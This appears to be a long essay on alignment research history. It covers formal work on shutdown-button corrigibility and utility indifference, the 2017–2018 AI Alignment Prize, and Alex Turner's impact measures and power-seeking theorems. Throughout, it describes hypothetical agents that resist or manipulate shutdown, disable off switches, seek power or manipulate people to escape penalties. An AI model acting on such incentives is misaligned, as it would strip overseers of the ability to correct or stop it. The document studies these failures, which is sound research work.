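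Suppose the factory agent has to write software for heavy machinery. Leaving out the code that stops the machines when someone presses the button saves 1 unit, which raises the agent's normal value from 100 to 101. If someone presses the button, the machines keep going and cause a disaster, which the shutdown function values at −1,000. The compensation is 101 − (−1,000) = 1,101, so the agent counts the disaster as −1,000 + 1,101 = 101. It therefore prefers the dangerous software, and would still do so even if the saving were far smaller or the disaster far worse.

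The fault comes from the minus sign in front of P. Any harm the agent does to its shutdown behaviour lowers P, which raises the compensation by the same amount. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a site that explained alignment ideas, draws the general lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

Soares and colleagues also found a deeper conflict. Until someone presses the button, their agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody ever will, and such an agent would never give up any output to keep a shutdown mechanism working. The fourth requirement therefore conflicts with the fifth if "otherwise" means that the agent must act like an ordinary one until someone presses the button. The requirements had looked compatible until someone wrote them down and tried to meet them all.

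A second failure involves a coin toss. The agent values heads at 10 and tails at 0, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It can also build an arm that presses its button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so N, the value the agent expects if nobody presses the button, is 10. The compensation gives it 10 after a press as well, so the agent builds the arm and shuts itself down whenever it gets bad news, as if this prevented the bad luck. If it can't reach the button, it may do something destructive so that people will press the button.

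Armstrong had recommended a chance event with a constant probability, ideally a quantum measurement, as the trigger. The agent could not have used an arm to make such a measurement depend on the coin. The later paper replaced the measurement with a button that the agent could influence, which showed how much the proposal had relied on a trigger beyond the agent's influence. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's newer version did give the agent a reason to keep its shutdown behaviour, but the agent still took bad gambles.

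Soares and his co-authors also rejected two simpler proposals. One was to punish the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. They objected that the agent would then look for ways to influence people that the programmers' definition of deception didn't cover. The other was to make the agent uncertain about its goal. But an agent told to learn what gives people the most internal satisfaction may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

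### Repairs and counterexamples in one discussion

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested a fix for the coin problem. The compensation would be based on what the agent could have achieved after the same observation if it had kept working, rather than on the average value if nobody presses the button. Tails would then be worth 0 with or without the arm, so the agent would gain nothing by building it.

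Another reader, who had no connection with MIRI, also tried to repair the fourth requirement. The initial attempt brought back the coin problem, as the first reader pointed out. The next version had the agent make its early decisions as though there were a fixed probability that it would have to shut down. If that probability is 20%, the factory agent values the safe software at 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 10 = 82, and the dangerous software at 0.80 × 101 + 0.20 × (−1,000) = −119.2. The agent now has a strong reason to write the safe software and no reason to influence the button.

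A MIRI researcher replied that the institute had found something similar but hadn't yet written it up, and asked whether anyone could find a flaw in it. Someone found one. Suppose the button is certain to be pressed, and a stranger offers the agent a deal in which it pays 1 unit now and receives 2 if nobody presses the button. A sensible agent would refuse. But after a press, the repaired agent still gives weight to an imagined world in which nobody pressed the button, and the deal earns 2 − 1 = 1 in that world. If the stranger ties the payment to the exact signal that the agent treats as a press, the agent accepts and loses its unit. The MIRI researcher agreed that this was a flaw.

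For a newcomer, this was unusually good feedback. Nobody had to trust anyone's research taste to see that the coin example or the deal was a problem. A later contest made counterexamples its main way of judging entries. But the reader who had proposed the fixed probability also said that outsiders had less reason to work on such questions when MIRI probably already had an answer. The MIRI researcher apologised for the delay in writing things up, but for the time being he could offer only praise and points on the forum.

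### Ryan Carey as a newcomer

Ryan Carey came to the problem from medicine. His CV lists a medical degree, a master's in bioinformatics and then a post as assistant research fellow at MIRI in 2016 and 2017. In its September newsletter, MIRI (2017) announced his first paper on shutdown and said he was leaving to work with the FHI researcher Owain Evans.

"Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (Carey, 2017) replied to "The Off-Switch Game", in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had given a more hopeful account of uncertain agents. They argued that a system learning what people value has a reason to obey an order to shut down, because the order is evidence about which actions are good. Carey accepted this but constructed scenarios in which a programmer's mistake about the possible goals removes that reason.

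Suppose a robot thinks that a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and that its owner knows which and will stop a bad plan. If it lets the owner decide, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, compared with 0 if it goes ahead regardless. But if the programmer mistakenly left out every goal that makes the plan bad from those the robot considers possible, the robot might think the plan is worth either +2 or +10. When the owner orders it to stop, it then concludes that the owner is wrong.

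Soares and colleagues had already made the general point with their example about drugs. Carey restated it in a model already used by supporters of agents that are uncertain about their goals, so those supporters could check which assumption failed. After that, they could claim that this uncertainty was enough only if they also assumed that the programmers had described the possible goals well.

Carey's *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, written in 2018, won a second prize in the AI Alignment Prize, according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement*. Carey was an intern at OpenAI that year, became a research fellow at FHI in November, and didn't begin his doctorate until 2020. In 2018 he was therefore still a junior contributor, though he had already published a paper on the subject and worked with several of the people who knew it best.

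Carey's later work gives a better idea of what he could do, though nobody judging him in 2018 could have known he would do it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a form of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. They prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, keeps people in control of their own decisions and avoids harm to the user. They also use their definitions to analyse three algorithms that others had proposed.

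### Theorems and proposals since 2024

Most of the early results concerned one formula at a time, leaving open the possibility that a cleverer one would work. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about whole classes of agents. They show that agents meeting some seemingly innocent conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. Anyone trying to design an agent that avoids this behavior has to say which of the conditions it violates.

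Decision theorists commonly assume that an agent can compare any two outcomes, but some researchers would drop this assumption. Their agent might prefer running a factory well to running it badly, but have no preference between either of these and shutting down today. It then has no reason to give anything up to change when it shuts down. The difficulty is ensuring that nobody can exploit these missing preferences by leading the agent through a series of bad trades.

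Elliott Thornley was also fairly new to the subject. According to the University of Oxford, he finished a doctorate there in 2022 and became a postdoctoral fellow in 2023. Much of his earlier work was on population ethics. His theorems built on those in the 2015 paper, and he first wrote them up for a contest. The earlier researchers had stated the problem clearly enough for a philosopher from another field to take it further.

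Others questioned the requirements themselves. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, which the third requirement forbids. If the system escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people about what it could do. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system might threaten people until they pressed the button. Goldstein argues that this problem isn't so serious, and that a system with access to its own button would simply press it. This is plausible if the system can always reach the button, but then it won't do much useful work unless something keeps it from pressing the button too early.

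*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility the only goal of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other AI systems on. Removing the normal goal avoids its conflict with the shutdown button. Max Harms, who was an engineering intern at MIRI in 2017, hoped that a nearly corrigible system would help people correct its remaining faults. After discussing the idea with other researchers, he reported that his proposed formal version would reward an agent for ruining the universe. Because he had written a formal version, he could find this flaw without building anything.

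*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) describes the first complete formal solution to the off-switch game. It separates an agent's values into five parts: deferring to people, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The parts are strictly ranked, so no gain on the task can make up for losing access to the switch, and the factory agent could no longer justify its dangerous software by saving 1 unit.

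Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent which put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Whether strict priorities cause this depends on what the agent can do in the model, so anyone who wanted to use Nayebi's theorem would need to check that first.

### Four tests for progress

These results suggest four questions to ask about a new piece of theory. Does it rule out a proposal that someone might otherwise have tried? Does it expose an assumption that people hadn't noticed? Is it exact enough for someone to prove something about it or find a counterexample? Does anyone else use it?

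Soares and colleagues wrote that they would ideally want a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", but admitted that nobody was close to formalising this. Suppose a newcomer calls such a system humble, writes H(a) = 1 if agent a is humble, and concludes that agents with H(a) = 1 will accept shutdown. The notation restates the original wish in a form that only looks more exact.

| Test | Armstrong's compensation term | The humble agent | When a judge can apply the test |
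|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exclude a proposal? | Yes, setting the value of shutdown by hand | No, nobody can tell which designs are humble | At once, if someone has stated the proposal exactly |
| Does it expose an assumption? | Yes, that an agent will keep the term when it rewrites itself | No | Sometimes at once, sometimes after years |
| Does it allow a proof or counterexample? | Yes, both | No, the newcomer can say that any agent that resists wasn't humble | At once |
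| Does anyone else use it? | Yes, MIRI did by 2014 | Perhaps as a slogan | Usually only after years |

The newcomer could improve the definition by saying, for example, that a humble agent assigns at least a 10% chance to its goal being wrong. A scenario like Carey's would probably refute this quickly, since an agent can doubt its goal and still leave the right goal off its list of alternatives. But the newcomer would learn something from the refutation, and so would the next person who thought of the same definition.

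A judge using these tests would not have to decide whether an idea was difficult. The compensation term looks obvious once explained, but a judge in 2010 could have distinguished it from a useless idea by asking what Armstrong had proved and what would count against it.

The same judge might easily have missed the assumption about the trigger. MIRI's researchers took some time to notice the coin problem in their own formula, although anyone who has seen the example can check it in a few minutes. So a reviewer who finds no hidden assumption in a new paper has only weak evidence that there isn't one.

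Whether other people use the work is the slowest test, and the result depends partly on luck. Koen Holtman, an independent contributor, wrote a paper on corrigible agents that got little attention. He said he couldn't entirely blame people, because the paper was full of dense mathematics. He was more upset that they neglected two follow-up papers that presented the same results more simply. A newcomer whom nobody cites may have done poor work, written it badly or not known the right people. If funders wait for citations, they will tend to support people whose names other researchers already recognise.

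### Whether the refinements reach real systems

A sceptic can accept every step in this history and still doubt that it matters. Sixteen years after Armstrong's proposal, nobody has a version of utility indifference that works for the most capable AI systems. Developers train these systems on examples and rewards instead of writing a utility function, so they have nowhere to add a compensation term. Theorists could keep finding and fixing flaws for decades without affecting how anyone builds AI.

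Soares and colleagues largely anticipated this in 2015. They called the button a toy model and thought it quite likely that the eventual account of corrigible reasoning would look nothing like their framework. They hoped to learn something general from the button. That aim makes their work harder to judge, because failure to apply the formulas doesn't count against it. It also isn't clear how far lessons from the button extend. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* says its approach to the button survives the objections to it, but concedes that Soares had a strong argument against using that approach for anything else.

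Some of this work applies to real learning methods. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied whether a system that learns by trial and error will learn to avoid interruptions. Arbital explains that Q-learning doesn't, because it estimates a situation's value from the best action available there, even if someone then interrupts it. A related method, SARSA, uses what actually happened next, so it may learn to avoid situations that lead to interruptions, but a simple change fixes this. Armstrong and Orseau got these results by excluding agents that can rewrite themselves, which also removed the requirement that the compensation term had failed to meet.

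Another option is to give up on theory and correct real systems whenever they resist. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that this would quickly fix the failures that people can detect but miss the important ones. That is a good reason not to rely on testing alone, but developers can't learn from a theorem about an idealised agent which undetected failures their own system has.

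*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* traces MIRI's confidence that alignment is difficult partly to technical intuitions its researchers gained from this kind of work. Repeated failure is some evidence that a problem is hard, at least for the methods people have tried. Outsiders can check the coin example and the minus sign for themselves, but they can't check in the same way whether these failures will also occur in systems that developers train. MIRI is again asking them to trust its research taste on that point.

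## The AI Alignment Prize of 2017 and 2018

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who both wrote on LessWrong, ran the AI Alignment Prize in four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers, funded it. Entrants chose their own problems, and nearly everything was left to the judges' opinion. Ryan Carey won his prize for work on the off-switch problem. MIRI mostly hired people its staff already knew, so an open contest gave outsiders another way to get money and attention for their work.

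### Rules and winners

The organisers asked for new technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about aligning AI systems smarter than people. Entrants had to post their work publicly, but it could be any length, and blog posts were eligible as well as papers. The organisers had no scoring system and warned that judging would be subjective. In the first two rounds, Christiano made the final decision.

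| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Minimum promised | Paid | Prizes | Paid per entry | Entries per prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 6 | under $375 | over 6.6 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 5 | $405 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $833 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 | $2,000 | 2.5 |

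LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000, as do the individual prizes.

In the first round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the top prize of $5,000 to Scott Garrabrant of MIRI for *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it, and Garrabrant classified the ways this can happen. For example, an employer who hires whoever scores highest on a test is partly selecting for luck, which is a different problem from applicants cheating. Five others got $2,000 each. One was Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI, whose draft on approximate computation had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers. The others were Tobias Baumann and Caspar Oesterheld of the Foundational Research Institute, and John Maxwell and Alex Mennen, who had no affiliation.

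The second round's prize money went mostly to established researchers. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave $5,000 to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University for a 67-page paper on possible sources of misalignment in learning systems. Garrabrant got $4,000, Stuart Armstrong $3,000 and Kosoy $2,000. The last $1,000 went to Alex Zhu, who was unaffiliated.

In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) awarded Kosoy $7,500 for an essay setting out her research agenda. They gave $2,500 to Alex Turner, a student who had been working on molecule design, for two posts on limiting an AI system's side effects. Turner then won $7,500 in the final round. Abram Demski and Garrabrant shared another $7,500 for *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Carey and Wei Dai, the early contributor to decision theory, got $2,500 each.

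Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won eight of the 17 prizes. Those eight were worth $38,000, including Demski's share. If one counts Maxwell, Mennen, Zhu, Turner and Carey as newcomers, then newcomers won 27% of the money in the first round, 7% in the second, 25% in the third and 50% in the last, when hardly anyone was still entering. This classification is rough, since Mennen had attended the 2017 AI Summer Fellows Program and Carey had worked at MIRI.

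### What the judges told entrants

In the first three rounds, the organisers published a sentence or two about each winner. They liked clear accounts of familiar ideas as well as new mathematics. They called Garrabrant's posts in the second round small but noticeable steps forward, and praised Zhu and Turner for starting good discussions with their posts. The judges didn't think much of Maxwell's overall proposal, but gave him a prize because they found the philosophical ideas around it intriguing. A beginner could learn from these remarks what kind of work the judges liked, but not why one entry won $5,000 and another $2,000. The announcement of the final winners had no such remarks.

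Garrabrant couldn't tell which of his four possible posts for the second round was best. Readers' votes ranked them in exactly the opposite order to his own ranking. He asked the judges to choose, and they accepted all four as his entry.

Unsuccessful entrants could get comments by email. Slepnev sent many of these emails and found he was mostly repeating himself, so he published the advice as *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*. He compared alignment to building a bridge from one bank of a river. The builders understand the mathematics, physics and computer science on their own side. On the far bank they can see things like desire, empathy and respect, which they imagine they understand but can't yet use. In his view, too many entrants built with materials from the far bank. He didn't think machine learning solved this, because a system might imitate human values well enough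 to pass many tests but do so for the wrong reasons.

One commenter replied that engineers often design from the top down. They sketch the whole system, break it into parts they don't yet know how to build, and then work on the parts. Dividing an impossible problem into several extremely difficult ones seems like progress. On this view, it is useful to point out that building a part would be as hard as solving the whole problem, but not that the part is still unspecified.

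Slepnev thought fundamental science was a better model than software. He told the commenter that his criterion was whether work advanced his understanding of alignment, and that the many pages of software design in the commenter's post hadn't done so. He also wondered whether the organisers should tell entrants to advance the frontier by an inch instead of trying to solve all of alignment at once.

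That would have been good advice before the first round, because it steers people away from restatement and towards something they might finish. But a beginner has trouble knowing where the frontier is, and even more trouble knowing what Slepnev already understands. *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* lists this as a common fault. Organisers believe they have explained what they want, but they haven't, and entrants waste time as a result. Not everyone understood Slepnev's advice even after it was published. One reader replied that desire, empathy and respect were simple patterns that anyone could easily understand.

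Feedback also came late for some entrants. One who submitted close to the first deadline got none until he asked for it after losing. In the second and third rounds, the organisers said they might comment on early entries but warned that they might have too many to read. For the fourth, they promised to try to comment on every early entry, and limited each person to one. Only ten people entered that round, so most of the beginners who could have used the help were no longer taking part.

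The organisers refused a request to list all the first-round entries because they wanted to draw attention only to the winners. Someone suggested publishing both lists with clear labels, which would have let newcomers compare the winning entries with the rejected ones. Some entrants had posted their links publicly anyway.

Winning entries could get better criticism than losing ones. A reader went through Everitt and Hutter's paper section by section and pointed out, for example, that by its measure two agents could count as misaligned even when the same policy was best for both. Everitt promised to update the draft. Another reader said under the first announcement that the length and seriousness of the entries had put them off commenting, because they felt they needed to set aside a solid block of time.

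### Why fewer people entered

Shrinking rewards can't explain the decline. The average payment per entry rose more than fivefold from the first round to the last. That average rises automatically when fewer people share the money, but the minimum that the organisers promised in advance also doubled after the first round and then stayed the same.

Lack of time doesn't explain the drop in entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev thought two and a half months might be too short, so they kept the fourth round open for five and a half. Entries came in at nearly five a week in the first round, then 3.4, 1.1 and 0.4 in the next three. The organisers' counts may exaggerate the drop after the second round, since they reported 37 entries for that round and 12 participants for the next, and one participant could submit several pieces. But they clearly saw a drop, which was why they extended the deadline.

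In the discussion of his and Mowshowitz's final announcement, Slepnev explained that the prize had been a novelty. This fits the timing, since entries were already behind the first round's pace a few weeks before the second deadline, even though the organisers had doubled the minimum. One commenter suggested that the early rounds had raised expectations too high, and that ten or twelve entries was a reasonable steady number for a prize of this size.

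Slepnev also thought the prize offered too little money and prestige. He didn't believe anyone would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Turner's account supports this. He spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on his first winning idea, on and off over a few months, and another 13 hours on the second post. Assuming twelve weeks of work on the first, he spent 73 to 133 hours in total and earned $19 to $34 an hour. An average participant in that round who put in the same time would have earned $6 to $11 an hour. Someone who worked on LessWrong said they hadn't entered because they would have needed about a month to produce anything that might win.

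These averages also leave out the financial risk of entering. *Notes on how prizes may fail* points out that people shouldn't gamble with their personal finances even when the odds are fair, and that many can't afford to work for months before being paid. Garrabrant and Kosoy had MIRI's support whether or not they won, while an unpaid beginner who lost received nothing for the work.

Slepnev suspected that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. A commenter thought larger sums should be properly tried, and that prizes might work if productive researchers could expect to live on them. A later contest, on eliciting latent knowledge, paid $274,000 and drew 197 entries, according to LessWrong. The average of $1,391 per entry was less than the alignment prize paid in its last round, so a larger total can attract many more people even if the average payment is lower. But the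 question in the later contest was also much more definite.

The same commenter argued that the decline should have corrected itself, because fewer entries meant a better chance of winning. In the last round, four entries in ten won a prize. Slepnev replied that prestige mattered more than money, and that a prize loses prestige when fewer people compete for it. Both effects are plausible. The number of entries barely fell between the last two rounds, which supports the commenter's argument, but the final round was more than twice as long.

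One participant thought instead that beginners entered once and stopped after seeing how polished and productive the winners were. The participant felt discouraged in the same way in the second round and would probably have given up if the prize had been their only motivation. They subtracted the last round's entries from the first's and estimated that about 30 people had dropped out. The true number may be higher, because some of the ten entrants in the last round probably hadn't entered the first. Looking professional also takes time. Turner spent 13 hours on his second post, including five making it look nice.

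### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Other readers lost interest because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the work regardless. One said that after the first round the prize had become an award for the best recent work on alignment, when it should have prompted work that wouldn't otherwise exist. The LessWrong worker said that none of the winners seemed to have a full-time project outside alignment. Turner answered that he had developed his first idea in his spare time while doing other research and finishing his coursework. The prize wasn't his only reason, though, because he had also used the idea for a statistics project and an application.

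This argument had begun in April 2018, when a reader objected to rewarding Everitt and Hutter's long paper, which had obviously been under way before the contest. The person who replied would otherwise have kept the money, so it was presumably Christiano. He wanted people who did good alignment work to have plenty of money, and thought that excluding work already under way would only save him money. He also thought the rule would be hard to apply, because every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had made a difference.

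That is a strong objection to the rule, since judges can't tell from a paper what its author would have done without a prize. It is a weaker defence of the prize itself. If Christiano mainly wanted to support established researchers, he could have given them grants without asking beginners to compete with them.

Another commenter defended the awards as an investment. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, the commenter argued, those not yet working on alignment will put in the effort only when they see that good work is reliably rewarded, and they might well need more than a year to notice this and learn enough. Expecting outsiders to beat the best existing work within six months assumes that alignment is fairly easy and that many people have the ability. The commenter wanted funders to commit to prizes well in advance, so that someone could start a six-month project confident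 that it would be rewarded. A doctoral student had hoped to enter later, once they had more to write up, and another reader had been preparing an entry for the fifth round, which was never held.

The prize ran for 14 months, so it hardly tested this theory. But the organisers announced each round only when they reported on the previous one, so anyone planning a year ahead would have risked the organisers losing interest in the prize as well as disliking the work.

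Two established winners said the prize had changed what they published. Garrabrant had left *Goodhart Taxonomy* about 20% written for months and probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. He thought finishing it had also got him writing publicly, which led to his later posts. By the second round, another entrant had worked with him to turn the taxonomy into a paper. Kosoy thought she probably wouldn't have written her research agenda without the prize, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but felt an essay would suit this contest. In hindsight, she thought writing it had been the right decision anyway.

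Kosoy's essay is the best argument for judging by opinion. A contest that rewarded only difficult proofs would have encouraged the habit that kept her from explaining herself. The judges particularly valued her explanation of why she chose her problems, which they found concrete enough to disagree with. Open Philanthropy had struggled to get this kind of explanation from MIRI during 100 hours of study and conversation.

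There is less evidence about beginners. After the first results, one amateur reported making a real effort on alignment because the contest seemed to show that serious researchers wanted ideas from people like them. It also helped that one winner was someone they had once argued with online. Another reader, whom Slepnev had personally encouraged to enter, planned to rush a piece out before the deadline. The reading he did for it was not useful, and he decided to finish the piece in his own time.

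Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, argues that prizes work well when funders know what they want but can't predict who will achieve it. If the winner is predictable, funders may as well pay that person in advance. The alignment prize fitted this description badly because it had no defined target, and after the first round Garrabrant and Kosoy were fairly predictable winners. Delaney considers AI policy a poor subject for prizes because people disagree about what a good project looks like, and the same was true of alignment theory in 2018.

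### Gradual rewards and the missing lessons

Slepnev proposed ending the prize, and the others agreed. His main reason was that he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing, and he had no good ideas for making it grow. Someone else in the discussion, possibly Christiano, still thought the prize was a good way to spend money and considered the time it required the main burden.

The discussion changed Slepnev's mind. He concluded that beginners need "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and that a fairly flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition. A subsidy would also share the risk more fairly. A student who has spent a month on a bad idea needs someone to point this out and enough money to try another one, and the prize usually provided neither.

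Subsidies are also difficult because the funder has to choose people before seeing their work, whereas an unknown person can submit finished work for a prize. One commenter suggested addressing this with two prizes. One would honour the best work in the field, and the other would pay for any piece that reached a set standard, minus any salary or grants the author had already received for it. Established researchers on full salaries would then get little from the second prize, and beginners wouldn't have to beat them to win it.

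Others wanted to reward mentors, perhaps by paying them when their students won. The objection was that senior researchers were short of time, and paying them to teach would take them away from research and from evaluating grants. Senior researchers could teach small teams instead of individuals, and people from other fields could teach general research skills. But one person, apparently Kosoy, could spare about four hours a week for new researchers and didn't know how to tell them.

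Slepnev based his conclusion on a handful of comments. One participant said their own experience might not be typical and recommended surveying the entrants, but nobody seems to have done so.

Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month, but he appears never to have published the write-up. Readers reminded him, as he had asked, and someone who later looked through his posts couldn't find it. LessWrong's page about the prize, last edited in September 2022, lists six posts by the organisers, all of them announcements or reminders. It refers readers to the last announcement and its comments for an explanation of why participation fell.

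## Alex Turner's doctorate and the costs of relying on senior judgement

Alex Turner won money in the last two rounds of the AI Alignment Prize while still a student. The record of how people judged him is unusually full. He posted his ideas as he developed them, established researchers criticised them in public, a funder explained why it was paying him, and in 2022 he published a long account of his own mistakes.

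Turner started a doctorate at Oregon State University in 2016 and first worked on computational chemistry. In 2018 he wanted to intern for the summer at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, and he remembers thinking that he would rather be expelled than miss it. He found a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety, though he didn't know how he would pay for it.

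### Whitelisting and Demski's comment

Turner's first idea was about side effects, one of the topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. Designers can't list every bad side effect, so Turner's *Worrying about the Vase* (2018) proposed listing the acceptable changes and penalising all others, which he called whitelisting. The agent keeps track of what it believes each object to be. If it turns a vase into shards, it receives a penalty in proportion to how much its beliefs changed, unless that change is on the list. In 100 small simulated worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases, while an agent with a whitelist broke none as long as its sensors were reasonably accurate.

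Turner listed the idea's problems himself, roughly from easiest to hardest, and ended with one he called clinginess. A whitelisting agent has a reason to prevent every change that isn't on its list, whoever causes it. It might stop its owner from breaking a vase, or put people in stasis so they can't break anything.

Abram Demski of MIRI replied that clinginess was "the most damning" of these failures. He argued that adding a safeguard to an already aligned AI system shouldn't misalign it, but that whitelisting would. Turner had thought solving this problem would be a very productive use of his entire summer, but he found an answer after about five hours of work on a flight home.

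This is the best example of how much a newcomer can gain from a senior researcher's judgement. Turner already knew about clinginess, but Demski told him which of several flaws to work on first. We can only infer from Turner's plans for the summer that this saved months, and he might have reached the last problem on his list quickly anyway. Still, the comment can't have taken Demski long to write.

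The rest of the comment was harsher. Turner had written that he was fairly confident whitelisting would contribute to safety in the short to medium term. Demski thought the field should discourage people from counting such work as alignment research, because he feared high scores on benchmarks would crowd out research like logical induction. Another reader worried that this would antagonise people working on nearer problems. Turner pointed out that his sentence about contributing to safety had also expressed doubt about whether whitelisting would work for more capable systems.

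Demski then said he regretted antagonising a newcomer and apologised for "being a jerk about it". Turner replied that he had flinched a bit, but had reminded himself that criticism from Demski was likely to be very good. That expectation was sensible, but it applied equally to the advice about clinginess and to the complaint Demski now regretted, so Turner had to judge the arguments themselves to tell which to follow.

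### The answer to clinginess

The simplest remedy is to penalise an agent only for things that wouldn't have happened if it had done nothing. This would still give the agent a reason to control its owner, because people react to what an agent does. Suppose the agent moves a vase within its owner's reach and the owner decides to break it. The vase would have survived if the agent had done nothing, so the agent would be penalised for the owner's choice.

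In Turner's *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), the agent compares taking each step with stopping there. By the time the owner reacts to the moved vase, the reaction appears on both sides of the comparison, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Turner also ignored any effect that the agent's later steps would undo. For example, an agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it isn't penalized for breaking it.

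Turner saw that this solution had a drawback. If an agent isn't penalized for people's choices, it can get people to do things it would be penalized for doing itself. He thought the trade-off might be fundamental, because he knew of no way to separate manipulation from ordinary influence without deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

One reader objected that the agent could put a vase on a conveyor belt and avoid the penalty when the belt broke it later. Turner replied that his method followed the consequences of each step to the end and would count the broken vase once, but agreed that his post didn't explain this. He had noticed the omission after the contest deadline and hadn't felt comfortable editing his entry.

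### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's next proposal was attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of goals it isn't pursuing, separate from its main task. The method doesn't need a list of objects or acceptable changes.

Let R(a) be the reward for plan a on the main task. For each other goal i, let Q_i(a) be how much of it the agent could achieve after plan a, and Q_i(∅) how much it could achieve after doing nothing. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

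R(a) − λ × average of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|,

where λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose a robot has to carry a box past a vase, and its two other goals are to put the vase in the window and to reach its charger. Let λ be 0.5.

| Plan | Reward | Attainable for the vase goal | Attainable for the charger goal | Average change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the short route and break the vase | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
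| Go around the vase | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Disable the off switch, then go around | 11 | 14 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

The robot goes around the vase, although nobody told it vases are valuable. It also leaves the off switch alone, because the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If its owner were going to break the vase anyway, the robot would have no reason to interfere, because it could achieve nothing with the vase whether it acted or not.

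Turner developed the method in a paper with his new adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. He discussed it in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research. After that paper, he found that even one randomly generated goal could make an agent cautious in complicated simulated environments. In January 2019, CHAI (2019) announced that Turner, its former intern, had won the AI Alignment Prize for the idea.

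### What the grantmaker relied on

Turner was paying for his doctorate by teaching, and he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on long-term risks to humanity, for one or more terms of funding. He planned to write what he called a "Limited Agent Foundations" thesis. He received $30,000, according to the fund's *April 2019* (2019). Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the decision, praised Turner's working habits more than his output. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, asked early what to study, started on open problems long before covering the usual background, and written his ideas up clearly. He had also recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team.

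But Habryka thought impact measures, the term for methods like Turner's, were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems, and various other researchers had told him they agreed. He asked readers not to take the grant as endorsing Turner's research direction, and worried that supporting it might draw attention away from better approaches.

He recommended the grant anyway because several researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work. Without their support, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none. He wrote that he was mostly deferring to others because he didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view of this case.

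The explanation was candid, and the decision was reasonable for someone with limited time. But readers couldn't tell who the trusted researchers were, how many he had asked or what they liked about the work. Some of them may already have encouraged Turner in other ways, in which case the prize, the collaboration and the private praise were not fully independent evidence.

### The power-seeking theorems

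Turner also studied whether most goals give an agent a reason to gain power, a more general question raised by the off switch in the example. Alignment researchers had long argued that they do, and Turner felt it should be possible to prove this.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), which he wrote with Tadepalli, Andrew Critch, Rohin Shah and Logan Smith, does so for certain simplified environments. For example, an agent might be able to let someone switch it off, or stay on and then choose one of three other final states. If rewards are assigned to the four final states at random, with the same odds for each, then each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best plan is to stay on for three quarters of the possible reward functions. If staying on led to 99 final states instead of three, the share would be 99%. The theorems apply this kind of reasoning to many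 environments in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, chose this paper as a spotlight, a distinction it gives to a small share of accepted papers. The reviewers could judge whether the theorems were correct, new and interesting, but it was harder for them to judge whether the theorems described the AI systems people would build.

Richard Ngo had challenged Turner on that point in an online discussion, arguing that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The best possible policy in anything like the real world would require infinite computing power, so he thought it was less like great skill than like having a cheat sheet. Turner compared his theory to a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere, which the physicist can make more realistic later. Ngo answered that some simple models leave people understanding less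 than before, and that Turner hadn't given a reason to think his was a good one. He added that training might give agents goals quite different from the rewards used to train them.

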